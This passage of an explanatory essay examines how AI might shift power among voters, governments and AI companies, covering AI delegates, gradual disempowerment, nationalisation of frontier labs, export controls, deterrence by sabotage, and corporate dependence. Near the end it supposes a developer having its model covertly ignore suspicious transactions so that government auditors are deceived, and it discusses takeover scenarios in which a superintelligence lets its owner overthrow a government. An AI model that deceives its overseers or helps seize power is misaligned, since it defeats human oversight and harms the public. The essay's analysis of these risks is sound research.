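
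### A delegate for everyone

Kulveit and colleagues suggest giving people AI delegates that would argue for their interests and keep pace with opposing AI systems. Davidson thinks such delegates could solve many problems of political oversight. Suppose Bridget has a completely loyal one, as capable as any in the world. It could find ten million other people a new bill would hurt and organise a campaign with their delegates by the evening.

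A person's AI delegate would still have only her resources to bargain with. It could threaten to move £50,000 of her money or promise her vote, but it couldn't make a company need her work. A billionaire's delegate could offer far more and could probably run on more compute. Delegates would therefore help people use the influence they have, which might be a great deal in a working democracy and very little in a dictatorship.

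Loyal delegates might also fail to cooperate. Suppose ten towns in an arms race are each advised by a superintelligent diplomat, and all ten diplomats can see that disarming together would be best. They might design an agreement that every town could verify, or each might look for a way to commit first and force the others to give in. One of the paper's co-authors considers it an open question whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter. AI should make it easier to check that others are keeping a promise, but it may help less with disputes over how to divide the gains.

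### Looking for signs of the process

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital. They would also count the major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems and measure how complex laws have become. Drago and Laine would track where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, and a large rise would suggest that governments were coming to depend on companies instead of workers. None of these numbers measures influence directly. For example, a long and complicated law may protect people well, and a government may tax companies heavily because voters asked it to.

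Research on how people would lose their influence is at an early stage. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) hypothesizes a chain from capable AI to lost jobs to lost autonomy but does not test it. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models the loss of jobs mathematically. In its model, the human share can fall smoothly as AI improves if people and machines work side by side in the same firms, but if some firms use only people and others only machines, a small improvement can drive all the human firms out of business at once. So people might not get a gradual warning even if AI improves steadily.

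*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of disempowerment in how people use language models. It distinguishes disempowerment from deferring to a model, which can be sensible. It also suggests that people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects human values less faithfully, important work could drift away from what people want while humans are still doing part of it. That would be evidence about work and culture, but the argument depends most on the claim that people who lose their jobs will also lose political influence, which would still need separate evidence.

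### Whether voters could act in time

A slow process should be easier to stop than a coup. Davidson argues that people will understand the problem much better once it has begun, and will have capable AI to help them respond. They will also want to stop it more as it gets worse.

Jedlička (2026) makes a related criticism from sociology in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He argues that scenarios such as that of Kulveit and colleagues include the feedback that worsens people's loss of influence but leave out the feedback that would slow it, such as protest and organised opposition. People also react to what they expect. Just as customers who believe a bank will fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money, people who expect superintelligence might cause a political upheaval before anyone has built it. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity". The possibility of such an upheaval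 makes a quiet loss of influence less likely, but the upheaval could also bring to power a government that cared even less about its citizens.

Kulveit and colleagues expect people to try to limit AI, for instance by requiring human oversight or taxing its profits. They regard most such measures as stopgaps, because the more useful the restricted AI would be, the more companies stand to gain by evading the rules. Countries that limited AI might also fall behind those that didn't, unless all of them agreed to the same limits.

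Many voters might also see no reason to protect themselves while they have the most power to do so. In several of Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages rise before they collapse, so voters might feel most prosperous just before employers stop needing them.

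## The view that states will take control of AI companies

Governments have their own reason to take control of AI, even though voters may be slow to restrain it. If AI came to decide who wins wars, a state that left it under private control would have a company on its territory that was better armed than its own army. People who expect states to prevail think no government would tolerate this for long.

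People who hold this view also think a government would win a contest with an AI company. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city, so their owners can neither hide them nor move them quickly. The chips come from a few manufacturers whose exports governments already license. An AI company has no soldiers, and it relies on the courts to stop its employees from selling its models to a rival. If police officers arrived with an order to shut down a data centre, the company could sue, but the courts are also part of the state.

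### A government project

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of a government takeover. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

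His main reason is that a chief executive with a superintelligence could overthrow the government, perhaps without any employees' help, since AI would by then do most of their work. Democracies put their armed forces under elected governments, and he sees no reason to treat a more powerful weapon differently. He also doubts that a company could keep Chinese spies away from its models without help from the intelligence agencies. And companies racing one another might ignore warning signs, whereas a single project with a comfortable lead could give up some of that lead to deal with them.

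American companies make parts for nuclear weapons but may not own a finished weapon. Aschenbrenner expects a looser arrangement for AI, similar to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Companies could sell civilian versions once the immediate danger had passed, as Boeing drew on its work on bombers to build the 707 airliner.

*AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the American think tank RAND, describes a stricter scenario, in which fear of a catastrophe leads the American government to seize control of AI together with a few allies such as Britain. These governments monopolise computing power, data centres, algorithms and skilled staff. Other governments start their own projects to avoid falling behind, and countries that can't keep up become poorer. This is one of four scenarios that the researchers used to prompt discussion among experts,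 not a forecast.

Pavel and colleagues doubt that regulation can contain AI, because they think computing power is too widely available. Hendrycks and colleagues think states can track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium, because few companies can make the chips. Both could be right about different systems, since a government can more easily control who trains the largest models than who runs a small one on a laptop.

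In November 2026, Aschenbrenner's deadline is still a year or two away. He was right that Washington would come to treat the leading models as a matter of national security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) notes that a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI a few months after his essay. But the frontier developers are still rivals, and there is no public sign of a secure site or of trillions of dollars from Congress. The forecast is also hard to test, because Aschenbrenner allows that the project could consist of defence contracts. If contracts like those the Pentagon signed with four competing AI companies in July 2025 count as a government project, the forecast could hardly have failed.

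*An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable* objects that armies also depend on electricity, steel and computing, and that these industries have stayed mostly private, with the state as a customer. But governments can tolerate private power stations because owning one doesn't enable its owner to defeat the army. The comparison works only if AI does not give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overpower all rivals combined. Aschenbrenner believes a lead of a few months could decide a war, which would make AI more like the atomic bomb.

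### The instruments of control

Nationalisation means taking a company into state ownership. Under "soft nationalisation", a government gains control through contracts, rules or partial stakes without owning the whole company. Kalash (2026) argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that this has already begun in many countries. The table lists the main instruments, roughly from weakest to strongest.

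| Instrument | What a government can command | What it cannot command |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | The terms on which it buys | What the company does for other customers |
| Export controls | Which foreigners may have chips or models | What the company builds |
| Security vetting | Who may do the research, and where | What they research |
| Release approval | Which models go on sale | How the company uses a model internally |
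| Equity stakes | A share of profits, and votes if the shares carry them | Daily management |
| Emergency production powers | Priority for its own orders, and the allocation of scarce supplies | The company's ownership |
| Full nationalisation | The company's managers and goals | Whether the researchers stay |

Procurement gives a government little power over a company with many other customers. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI were worth up to $200 million each. By May 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at nearly $47 billion a year (Fortune, 2026), so its contract was worth at most about 0.4% of that.

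Export controls have proved stronger than they look. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*, and within hours Anthropic withdrew the models from all customers to be sure of complying. Officials were worried about a way to bypass the models' safeguards against hacking, a problem Anthropic considered narrow. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, knew of no earlier American use of export controls like this.

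The department lifted the order on 30 June, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic restored access the next day. With one letter and no new law, the department had taken two of the world's most capable models off the market for nearly three weeks. If Bridget's insurer in Leeds had been using Fable 5, it would have lost its claims assessor on a Friday night because of a dispute between an American company and its government. But the order could only stop Anthropic from doing things, not make it build a weapon or hand over its models.

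Security vetting could slow a company's research by excluding some of its staff. *America's Superintelligence Project* claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier developer. If officials believe this, they may demand the security measures Aschenbrenner expects, including constant monitoring of researchers and limits on their freedom to leave.

Some companies are willing to accept a requirement that regulators approve their models before release. The journalist Spencer Ackerman reports in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that Anthropic has drafted a bill that would let regulators block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage. But a rule that covers only releases would not restrain a company that kept its best model to itself, and a superintelligence could design weapons or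 trade shares without being released.

The American government's equity stake in Intel gives it very little control over the company. In August 2025 President Trump called on Intel's chief executive to resign over past ties to China. Days later, CBS News reports, he announced that Intel had agreed to give the government about 10% of the company. Under the terms Intel published, the government has no seat on the board and no special right to information, and it must vote with the board on most questions. If Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip-making business, the government may buy another 5% cheaply, which makes such a sale less attractive to Intel.

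The government has more control over US Steel, where it holds only a "golden share" that lets it veto some decisions. It has used this share to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. The government had no stake in Nvidia in November 2026, when the board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive less than two weeks after removing him. Mint reports allegations that the board gave way to intense lobbying from the White House. The size of a government's stake is therefore a poor guide to its influence. Trump could already pressure Intel before the government owned any of it.

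Emergency powers go further. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president compel companies to accept and prioritise defence contracts. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the president might also use it to direct chips to a government project, leaving nobody else with enough to train a frontier model. This would come close to nationalisation without a change of ownership. But these powers have legal limits, as Ackerman explains in Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the steel industry, and the next year Congress let the act's power to requisition property lapse.

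Full nationalisation would probably need a new law. A former engineer at a frontier developer, writing as jhallard, assumes in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (2026) that a sufficiently determined government could change the law, and asks what would happen next. AI companies "are not steel foundries", jhallard argues, because their researchers can easily find other jobs. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within a week.

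This protection should weaken as AI takes over the research. If a company's models did nearly all of its work, a government that seized the models and the chips would have most of what made the company valuable, even if the staff left.

### How rival states might deter one another

A government that took over its AI companies might alarm other states more than the companies did. Hendrycks and colleagues ask how China would react if the United States built a superintelligence project in the desert. China would be in danger along with everyone else if the Americans lost control of the system, and might be at their mercy if they kept control, so it would have good reason to stop the project early. Satellites could easily find the data centre, and nothing could reliably protect it from hypersonic missiles. Building it underground would take three to five times as long and could bring the total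 cost to several hundred billion dollars.

Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. No state would try for a decisive strategic advantage, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The rivals would start by spying on the project, then secretly corrupt its training runs so that the finished model performed badly. If that failed, they could openly hack the cooling system or a nearby power plant. As a last resort, they could bomb the data centre or threaten targets unrelated to AI.

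To keep this standoff stable, states would tell one another in advance which projects they would attack and how. They would also build data centres far from cities, allow inspections, and stop smugglers from supplying chips to terrorists or reckless governments.

The argument supports state control of AI but not a state monopoly. A government can't credibly promise that nobody on its territory is racing towards superintelligence unless it can stop its own companies from doing so. If a company raced anyway, the government would have to deal with sabotage or even missiles from other states. So each government has reason to find out what its companies are training, even if it doesn't want to run them.

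The analogy with nuclear weapons is weak in some respects. A missile launch is a clear event, while AI improves gradually, so states may disagree about when a project has become intolerable. They may also have little time to decide. Hendrycks and colleagues consider an intelligence explosion that fits ten years of progress into one. At that speed, if a rival took two months to notice and respond, the project would meanwhile have made 20 months of progress at today's pace. Secret sabotage might also delay a project without deterring anyone, because training runs often go wrong by themselves, and the victim might blame bad luck and try again.

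### China and the states that must bargain

China's government already directs its companies more than the US government does. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors, whereas the US government's 10% stake in Intel came with no board seat. According to Lawfare, the Chinese government gives AI developers money and privileged access to computing power, in line with its national security priorities. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, companies, universities and the armed forces share technology. In another of the RAND scenarios, this sharing helps Chinese developers overtake American ones.

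But a government that controls its companies can't necessarily make them produce a breakthrough. The experts Pavel and colleagues consulted in 2023 thought China was highly unlikely to produce a major new advance, because the United States was better at encouraging private innovation. They expected China to do better at applying existing AI.

Most governments have no frontier developer to command, so some are trying to build up their own companies. According to Kalash, India may take a small stake in the AI company Sarvam in return for public support, the European Union is financing "AI factories", and the Gulf states are investing their sovereign wealth. France promotes its own developer, Mistral. These efforts could give a country models good enough for its tax office or hospitals, and some protection if a foreign supplier cut it off, but it would still have to bargain for the very best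 models.

Aschenbrenner imagines two kinds of bargain. The American project would include allies with something to contribute, such as Britain, where Google DeepMind is based, or Japan and South Korea, which are part of the chip supply chain. If other countries gave up building superintelligence themselves and accepted safety rules, the project's members would share the peaceful benefits with them and promise not to use superintelligence to attack them.

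His model for the closer alliance is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb. In 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which stopped the sharing of nuclear secrets, and Britain had to finish a bomb on its own, which it did in 1952. This precedent should worry a junior partner, because a country that had abandoned its own AI research might never catch up after being cut off.

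### The argument over nationalisation

People who disagree about most other things support a government takeover of AI companies. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* quotes Altman saying it "might be better if building AGI were a government project". Ackerman, who is on the left, wants the government to confiscate the companies without paying their owners. He argues that if AI is as vital to national security as the companies say, it is too important to leave to a few billionaires. He would use the Defense Production Act to set prices for the companies' services so low that the result would be close to confiscation, though he accepts that the act may not allow outright nationalisation.

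Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, propose that the US government take over the two companies if investors lose faith in them. The government could then align their models with democratic values instead of profit. A failing company would be cheap to buy but might be expensive to run. Fortune argues that even a partial stake in companies that lose tens of billions of dollars a year would amount to a bailout.

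Adam Thierer rejects both hard and soft nationalisation in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He expects officials to favour particular companies, and companies to put their effort into pleasing officials. His best example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to set American airlines' routes and fares. President Carter appointed the economist Alfred Kahn to reform the board, but Kahn found it so protective of existing airlines that he thought only abolishing it would help passengers.

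This argument is persuasive for ordinary AI products, which newcomers can make better or cheaper, but less so for a superintelligence that could serve as a weapon, since few people want a competitive market in weapons. There may also be little competition to protect, because Aschenbrenner expects the cost of training to leave only two or three leading developers.

State ownership might also give companies more influence over the government. *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* points out that Norway's public fund owns large stakes in oil companies but does not seem to have made them greener. A government that profits when Nvidia's shares rise has a reason to help Nvidia sell more chips. To reduce such conflicts of interest, Kalash would put the shares in a separate fund and cap or suspend its votes, although a fund that can't vote can't control the company. Senator Bernie Sanders's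 bill would instead give the government votes and board seats so that it could block decisions it considered harmful (Cato Institute, 2026).

Thierer's most serious objection is that a takeover would remove a check on the government. People now get information from competing models that the state doesn't run. If officials ran them, they could influence the answers people get about the government. Thierer notes that the head of the broadcasting regulator has already threatened stations' licences over their coverage of the war with Iran. Companies can also refuse a government's requests, as Anthropic did when it denied the Pentagon some uses of its models, but the head of a nationalised company who refused could be fired.

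Aschenbrenner replies that the American armed forces could already seize power if they wanted to. In his view, the constitution, the courts and generals who would refuse illegal orders prevent this, and nobody thinks private companies should have nuclear weapons as an extra safeguard. He suggests that the Senate confirm the project's senior officials, because Congress as a whole knew nothing about the original Manhattan Project.

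A general's refusal to carry out an unlawful order would do much less to stop it once machines had replaced the soldiers, and the company that made the machines might be one of the few organisations still able to refuse. Relying on the company as a safeguard would be dangerous, because a chief executive who could defy an unlawful order could also defy a lawful one.

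## The view that AI companies will outgrow states

Some writers expect AI companies to become strong enough to defy even lawful orders, or governments to become so weak that they stop giving such orders. Their case combines three claims: companies are taking over powers that states used to have, governments are losing capacity because they move too slowly, and governments are coming to depend on companies for defence and administration. Each could be true without the others. For example, a well-run government might depend heavily on one supplier, and a failing government might leave behind chaos rather than powerful companies.

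### Powers that companies have gained

The political scientist Ian Bremmer, in *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, summarises an argument he made in Foreign Affairs in 2021. He calls the emerging world order "technopolar", because a handful of technology companies now rival states for influence, as the two superpowers rivalled each other in the bipolar order of the Cold War. After rioters attacked the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook and Twitter banned President Trump, and Amazon, Apple and Google cut off Parler, a social network the rioters had used. Congress and the courts, in Bremmer's account, were powerless to respond. He also credits Microsoft, not the intelligence agencies, with discovering Russian hackers inside American government networks. (The security firm FireEye actually found them first, but that was a private company too.)

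Powerful companies are not new, and Bremmer gives the East India Company as an example. But he thinks earlier companies had to work through governments, at least nominally, whereas technology companies write the rules of a digital world they built themselves. As more of life moves online, their power should grow.

The bans are weaker evidence of corporate power than they seem. Facebook excluded a customer, as any shopkeeper can, though on a far larger scale. It couldn't arrest Trump or stop him from running for office. He became president again four years later, and Facebook's owner, Meta, agreed to pay $25 million to settle his lawsuit over the ban.

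AI could extend this power beyond the internet. Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) argue in the Foreign Affairs article *The AI Power Paradox* that outside China a few companies decide what AI models can do, who may use them and for what. They expected those companies to determine AI's path for at least the next few years, whatever the EU or the US government did. This was less true by June 2026, when the Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models off the market. Bremmer and Suleyman also want companies to attend international AI summits and sign the resulting agreements, though without the full rights of states. Suleyman had an interest in this proposal because he was running an AI company, Inflection AI, at the time. Still, an agreement seems unlikely to work if the only people who understand the technology take no part in it.

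Bremmer has since revised his view. In 2021 he imagined three futures: companies take control of the digital world, states divide it between them, or a technological elite replaces the state altogether. In *The Technopolar Paradox*, also in Foreign Affairs, Bremmer (2025) finds that none has quite happened. Companies did gain power. Elon Musk, for example, blocked a Ukrainian attack by refusing to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea. But governments fought back with export controls and subsidies, and China brought its technology firms fully under control. Bremmer now expects a "technopolar" United States, where companies increasingly shape national policy, to face a China where the state commands them.

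One of his reasons counts against the view that companies will outgrow states. He thinks AI, aerospace and energy companies need government support to grow, though earlier internet companies did not. A company that needs permits, power lines and protection from foreign rivals has more to gain from influencing the government than from escaping it.

### Governments that move too slowly

Bremmer and Suleyman worry mainly that AI advances faster than governments can regulate it. The European Parliament passed a draft of the EU's AI Act in June 2023, but the act was not due to apply in full until 2026. By Bremmer and Suleyman's figures, the computing used to train the most powerful models had grown tenfold a year for a decade. At that rate, a law that took three years to come into force would apply to models trained with a thousand times as much computing as those its drafters knew. With fivefold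 annual growth, they would still be trained with 125 times as much. In 2026 the EU lengthened the delay by postponing the act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

However, governments write rules much more slowly than they issue orders. The order against Anthropic's models, for example, took effect within hours. A slow government can still stop companies from acting, but it will have more trouble deciding what it wants them to do, which takes expertise and usually some agreement among legislators.

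In *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), the economist Samuel Hammond imagines where this slowness could lead if AI keeps improving while the American government hardly changes. In his scenario, the drug regulator falls behind on approving new medicines, so patients buy them on grey markets. AI makes suing so cheap that the courts can't keep up, and companies take their disputes to private AI arbitrators that can settle them in an afternoon. Tax revenue falls as income moves from workers to owners, and AI accountants make everyone's tax affairs too complicated to audit. Teaching and policing become very expensive compared with what machines make, so residents who can afford it buy AI tutors and security drones. By the late 2030s the federal government mostly awards contracts, and in the 2040s many cities turn themselves into company towns.

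Hammond cites Uber as a small-scale precedent. City governments used to regulate taxis, but passengers preferred an app that matched them with drivers and rated both. In New York, taxis' share of the market fell from about 90% to 10% in five years, and much of the job of keeping passengers safe passed from a public commission to the platforms. But in 2018 the city capped the number of ride-hailing cars, and soon afterwards it set minimum pay for their drivers.

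Hammond also argues that AI will strengthen companies more than liberal governments, because constitutional rights restrict governments more than they do companies. Suppose software could tell from a video whether somebody was lying. The police might not be allowed to use the software on a suspect, because the American constitution protects people from being forced to incriminate themselves. But an employer could secretly run it on a recording of a job interview. American law already restricts lie detectors at work, though Hammond doubts that anyone could enforce the restriction once people could break it with just a phone.

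His own historical examples give some reason to expect the opposite. He cites a study by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, who found that the American federal bureaucracy grew in the nineteenth century partly because railways and the telegraph let politicians monitor distant officials. AI should make monitoring easier still. He also says that the printing press contributed to England's civil war but later helped create the modern nation-state. AI auditors could make tax returns easier to check, even if AI accountants make them more complicated.

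Hammond accepts that AI could strengthen governments, perhaps far too much. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn of both a "despotic Leviathan", a state that uses AI to watch and control everybody, and an "absent Leviathan", a state that loses its legitimacy to private groups that use AI better. Much depends on how quickly governments adopt AI, and Hammond forecasts decline largely because he assumes the American government will be slow to do so.

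### Depending on the supplier

A government that adopts AI quickly will probably have to buy it. Hammond says the government carried out the Manhattan and Apollo projects itself, but he describes a future in which it gives such projects to Amazon, Google or SpaceX and couldn't build its own cloud computing system.

The contrast is too sharp, because companies did much of the work on both projects. DuPont built and ran the reactors that made plutonium for the Manhattan Project, and Grumman built the lander that took astronauts to the Moon. But the government owned the reactors and had scientists who understood them, so when DuPont left in 1946, General Electric took over and kept them running. A government that rents a superintelligence may not be able to hand the system to another company, because the model would run on the first company's computers and perhaps only that company's staff,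 or its AI, would know how to maintain it.

Suppose the office that pays Bridget's benefits relies on an AI model rented from a company to decide what each person should get. The government might be able to change suppliers within a year, but Bridget needs money every month. If the company threatened to withdraw the model in a dispute over tax, ministers would have a strong reason to settle, even if they were sure to win in court.

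Governments can prepare for this by hiring several suppliers, keeping a copy of the model on their own computers, and training enough staff to run a simpler system in an emergency. These measures cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong, so they are an obvious target for cuts. Bremmer argued in 2025 that the Trump administration's cuts to the civil service had weakened the American state so badly that technology companies might become essential to fill the gap. If he is right, the dependence would come partly from a political choice, which a later government could try to reverse.

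### How big the companies are

AI companies are growing quickly, but the largest governments are still much bigger. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about $68 billion a year. It had only about 5,300 employees.

OpenAI's annualised revenue is less certain. In September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put it near $70 billion. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, says the figure has since come down to $50 billion, partly because of different accounting. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives the same number for the end of November, without citing a source.

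The American government collected $5.4 trillion in the 2026 fiscal year, according to UA.News' *CBO estimates October US deficit at $409 billion* (2026). The large technology companies that supply much of the computing fall in between. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion that year, and two of them later raised their plans. The table's figures for Chile, Sweden and Britain are approximate.

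| | Billions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue | 50 |
| Anthropic's revenue | 68 |
| Chile's central government revenue | 75 |
| Sweden's government revenue, including local government | 300 |
| Planned investment by four large technology companies | 725 |
| Britain's government revenue | 1,500 |
| US federal revenue | 5,400 |

News reports often mislead by comparing a company's market value with a country's GDP. The $1.4 trillion valuation Anthropic hoped for when it went public is an estimate of what all its future profits are worth today, whereas GDP is what a country produces in a single year.

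Anthropic's revenue would have to grow about 80-fold to match the federal government's. If a company's revenue is multiplied by $g$ each year, the number of years this takes is

$$t = \frac{\ln(\text{government revenue}/\text{company revenue})}{\ln g}$$

| Growth in revenue | Years for Anthropic | Years for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Threefold a year | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| 50% a year | 11 | 12 |
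| 20% a year | 24 | 26 |

Because growth compounds, how long it lasts matters far more than which company we start from or whether OpenAI's revenue is $50 billion or $70 billion. Anthropic's revenue over the twelve months to September was about 13 times that of the previous twelve months, so tenfold growth is possible for a year. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from more than 140% to about 47%. Even 47% a quarter would close the gap in about three years. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, hardly changed between September and November.

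A company could in principle find enough customers. Employers worldwide pay workers very roughly $60 trillion a year. If AI took over a fifth of that work at half the price, it would bring in $6 trillion a year. But today's AI can't do that much of the work, and several developers would share the revenue and undercut one another's prices. The table also holds the government's revenue constant. That revenue rose by about 3% in 2026, and growth at that rate would hardly matter over two years but would add several years to the slowest scenario.

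### Why revenue isn't the power to tax

Even if Anthropic did take in $5.4 trillion a year, it would still be much weaker than the American government, because its customers could cancel their service. Swedes, for example, can't stop paying Swedish taxes unless they leave the country. A government can also raise taxes without offering anything more in return, and send bailiffs to anyone who refuses to pay.

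The company would pay tax too. If $1.6 trillion of its revenue were profit, it would owe about $340 billion at the current federal rate of 21%. So the government's revenue would grow along with the company's, unless the company avoided the tax or persuaded Congress to lower it.

Companies have also already committed much of their revenue. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI lost $10.9 billion on sales of $10 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion over the coming years, nearly all of it on computing, with suppliers that include Amazon and Google. This shows how many resources the company can command, but also how much it depends on others. The American government ran a far larger deficit, $1.9 trillion in one year, but investors keep lending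 to it because they know it can tax, while OpenAI has to persuade investors that customers will one day pay enough.

A price can work like a tax if the customer has no alternative. Suppose a bakery would earn £50,000 a year with AI but go bankrupt without it, because all its competitors use AI. A company that controlled the only good AI could charge the bakery almost the whole £50,000. If two companies with equally good AI competed, the price would fall towards the cost of running the model. So whether AI companies gain anything like a power to tax depends heavily on whether one developer gets far ahead of the others. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very serious outcome, in which AGI concentrates the world economy so radically that democratic institutions break down.

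A very rich company could also hire guards and buy drones today, and with a superintelligence it might design better weapons than any army has. A government would probably act long before the company had such weapons, so its best chance would be to avoid a confrontation until the government could no longer win one.

### Would there still be corporations?

Superintelligence might change corporations as much as governments. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why companies exist when people could buy each piece of work on the market. He answered that using the market is costly, because a buyer has to find a supplier, agree on a price, write a contract and check the result. A company avoids some of these costs by hiring people and telling them what to do, but managing them is also costly. It tends to grow until managing one more task costs as much as buying it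 from someone else.

Suppose assessing a claim takes £20 of labour, whoever does it. Bridget's old insurer could spend another £6 on finding and checking an outside assessor, or £4 on managing an employee, so it hires Bridget. If AI lowers the cost of dealing with outsiders to £1 and the cost of management to £2, the insurer will buy its assessments from outside, but if management falls to 50p instead and dealing with outsiders is still £1, it will keep doing them itself. AI makes both arrangements cheaper, so we can't tell from Coase's theory alone whether companies will grow or shrink.

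Dwarkesh Patel expects companies to become much larger. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), he points out that a company could copy its best AI worker, with everything it knows, as many times as it could afford. The copies could share what they learned, and an AI chief executive could follow the whole business in a way no human can. AI companies might therefore lose much less efficiency as they grow than human companies do, since human companies struggle with distorted messages and a shortage of skilled people.

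Patel doesn't think one company would necessarily take over the whole economy. Plans have to be tested against something the planner doesn't control, which for a company is whether it makes a profit. A company that bought everything from itself could waste resources for years without finding out. A superintelligence might be better at spotting its own mistakes, but copies of the same system might all make the same ones.

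Other economists emphasise how cheap market transactions could become. *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), by Peyman Shahidi and colleagues, considers AI agents that search, negotiate and sign contracts for people. If these agents made it almost free to deal with strangers, there would be less reason to bring workers together in one company. Hammond similarly imagines businesses worth billions of dollars, each with three human founders, and AI systems that contract with one another so quickly that it is hard to say where one company ends and the next begins. But cheaper transactions also create new costs. If every job applicant's agent can apply for ten thousand jobs, for example, employers have to pay for agents to sort through the applications.

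Even if most companies were tiny, a few could still have most of the power. The tiny companies would need models and chips, which cost far more than three founders could afford, so they would probably rent them from the same few developers. Millions of small shops already sell through Amazon without making it weaker.

Hammond applies Coase's theory to governments as well. If 100,000 people who live near a factory tried to bargain with its owners over pollution, it would take far too long, so the government taxes or limits the pollution instead. If each resident had an AI agent, they might reach a deal in an afternoon, which would remove one reason to have a government. But a resident could refuse to contribute and breathe the cleaner air anyway, and somebody would have to make the factory keep its promise. Hammond used to be an anarchist, but changed his mind partly because he came to think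 that small self-governing communities would be conquered or merge for protection, and something like states would form again.

A corporation might also continue to exist in law after it stopped being an organisation of people. English law requires every company to have at least one human director, but doesn't require that director to do any of the work. A company run entirely by AI could still own data centres and be sued, and its shareholders would still expect the profits. It would need a court to uphold its property rights and its shareholders' claim to those profits.

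### Law, and the machines that enforce it

The main reply to the view that companies will outgrow states is that companies depend on states. Bremmer concedes that corporations are "state creations", and that their servers, money and staff are all in some state's territory. *The Rise of Web3* (Khanna and Srinivasan) reports that the political scientist Stephen Walt answered Bremmer by arguing that states would remain dominant. If a government stopped recognising a company's property, the company would have to defend its data centres itself, and its customers could stop paying without being sued.

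A company could look for a friendlier government, and many countries would welcome it. But even if it managed to move its data centres, it would then depend on its new host. It might get better terms by making governments compete for it, as companies already do over tax, but it would still need at least one of them to protect it.

The counter-reply is that governments may come to use the companies' own systems to enforce the law. In Hammond's forecast, private infrastructure providers end up deciding who may deploy new AI systems, because governments can no longer do so. Older government powers could also pass to private companies. For example, the tax office might use a developer's model to choose which companies to audit, prosecutors might use it to prepare cases, and the police might use it to plan operations. If the government then investigated the developer, it would have to trust the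 developer's own model or work without it.

The developer could refuse covertly by having its model ignore a suspicious transaction, and officials who had used no other system for ten years might be unable to tell. This would be a crime, and an employee might report it, as long as human employees still knew what the model was doing.

The counter-reply is strongest if one company supplies all of the government's AI. Otherwise, the tax office could check one developer's accounts with a rival's model, and the rival would have a strong incentive to help. A dispute would also be less disruptive if the government ran the model on its own computers, where it would keep working at least until it became outdated. A company could shut off a rented model the same day. The police could still seize the machines in the data centre, but they might have to plan the raid without the AI system they normally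 use.

Khanna and Srinivasan reject the choice between Bremmer's and Walt's views because they think technology is changing what companies and states are. If a police force can't work without a company's model, and the company can't keep its data centres without the police, it becomes harder to say which of them is enforcing the law.

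## The view that state and company power will merge

A government and an AI company that depend on each other have little to gain from a fight, so some writers think it is a mistake to ask whether states or companies will win. Governments and AI companies might stay separate but make each other stronger. A few people at the top of both might use AI to take power from everyone else. Or ministries and companies might keep their names while AI systems made the decisions, in which case it would hardly matter which was formally in charge.

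### Governments and companies that strengthen each other

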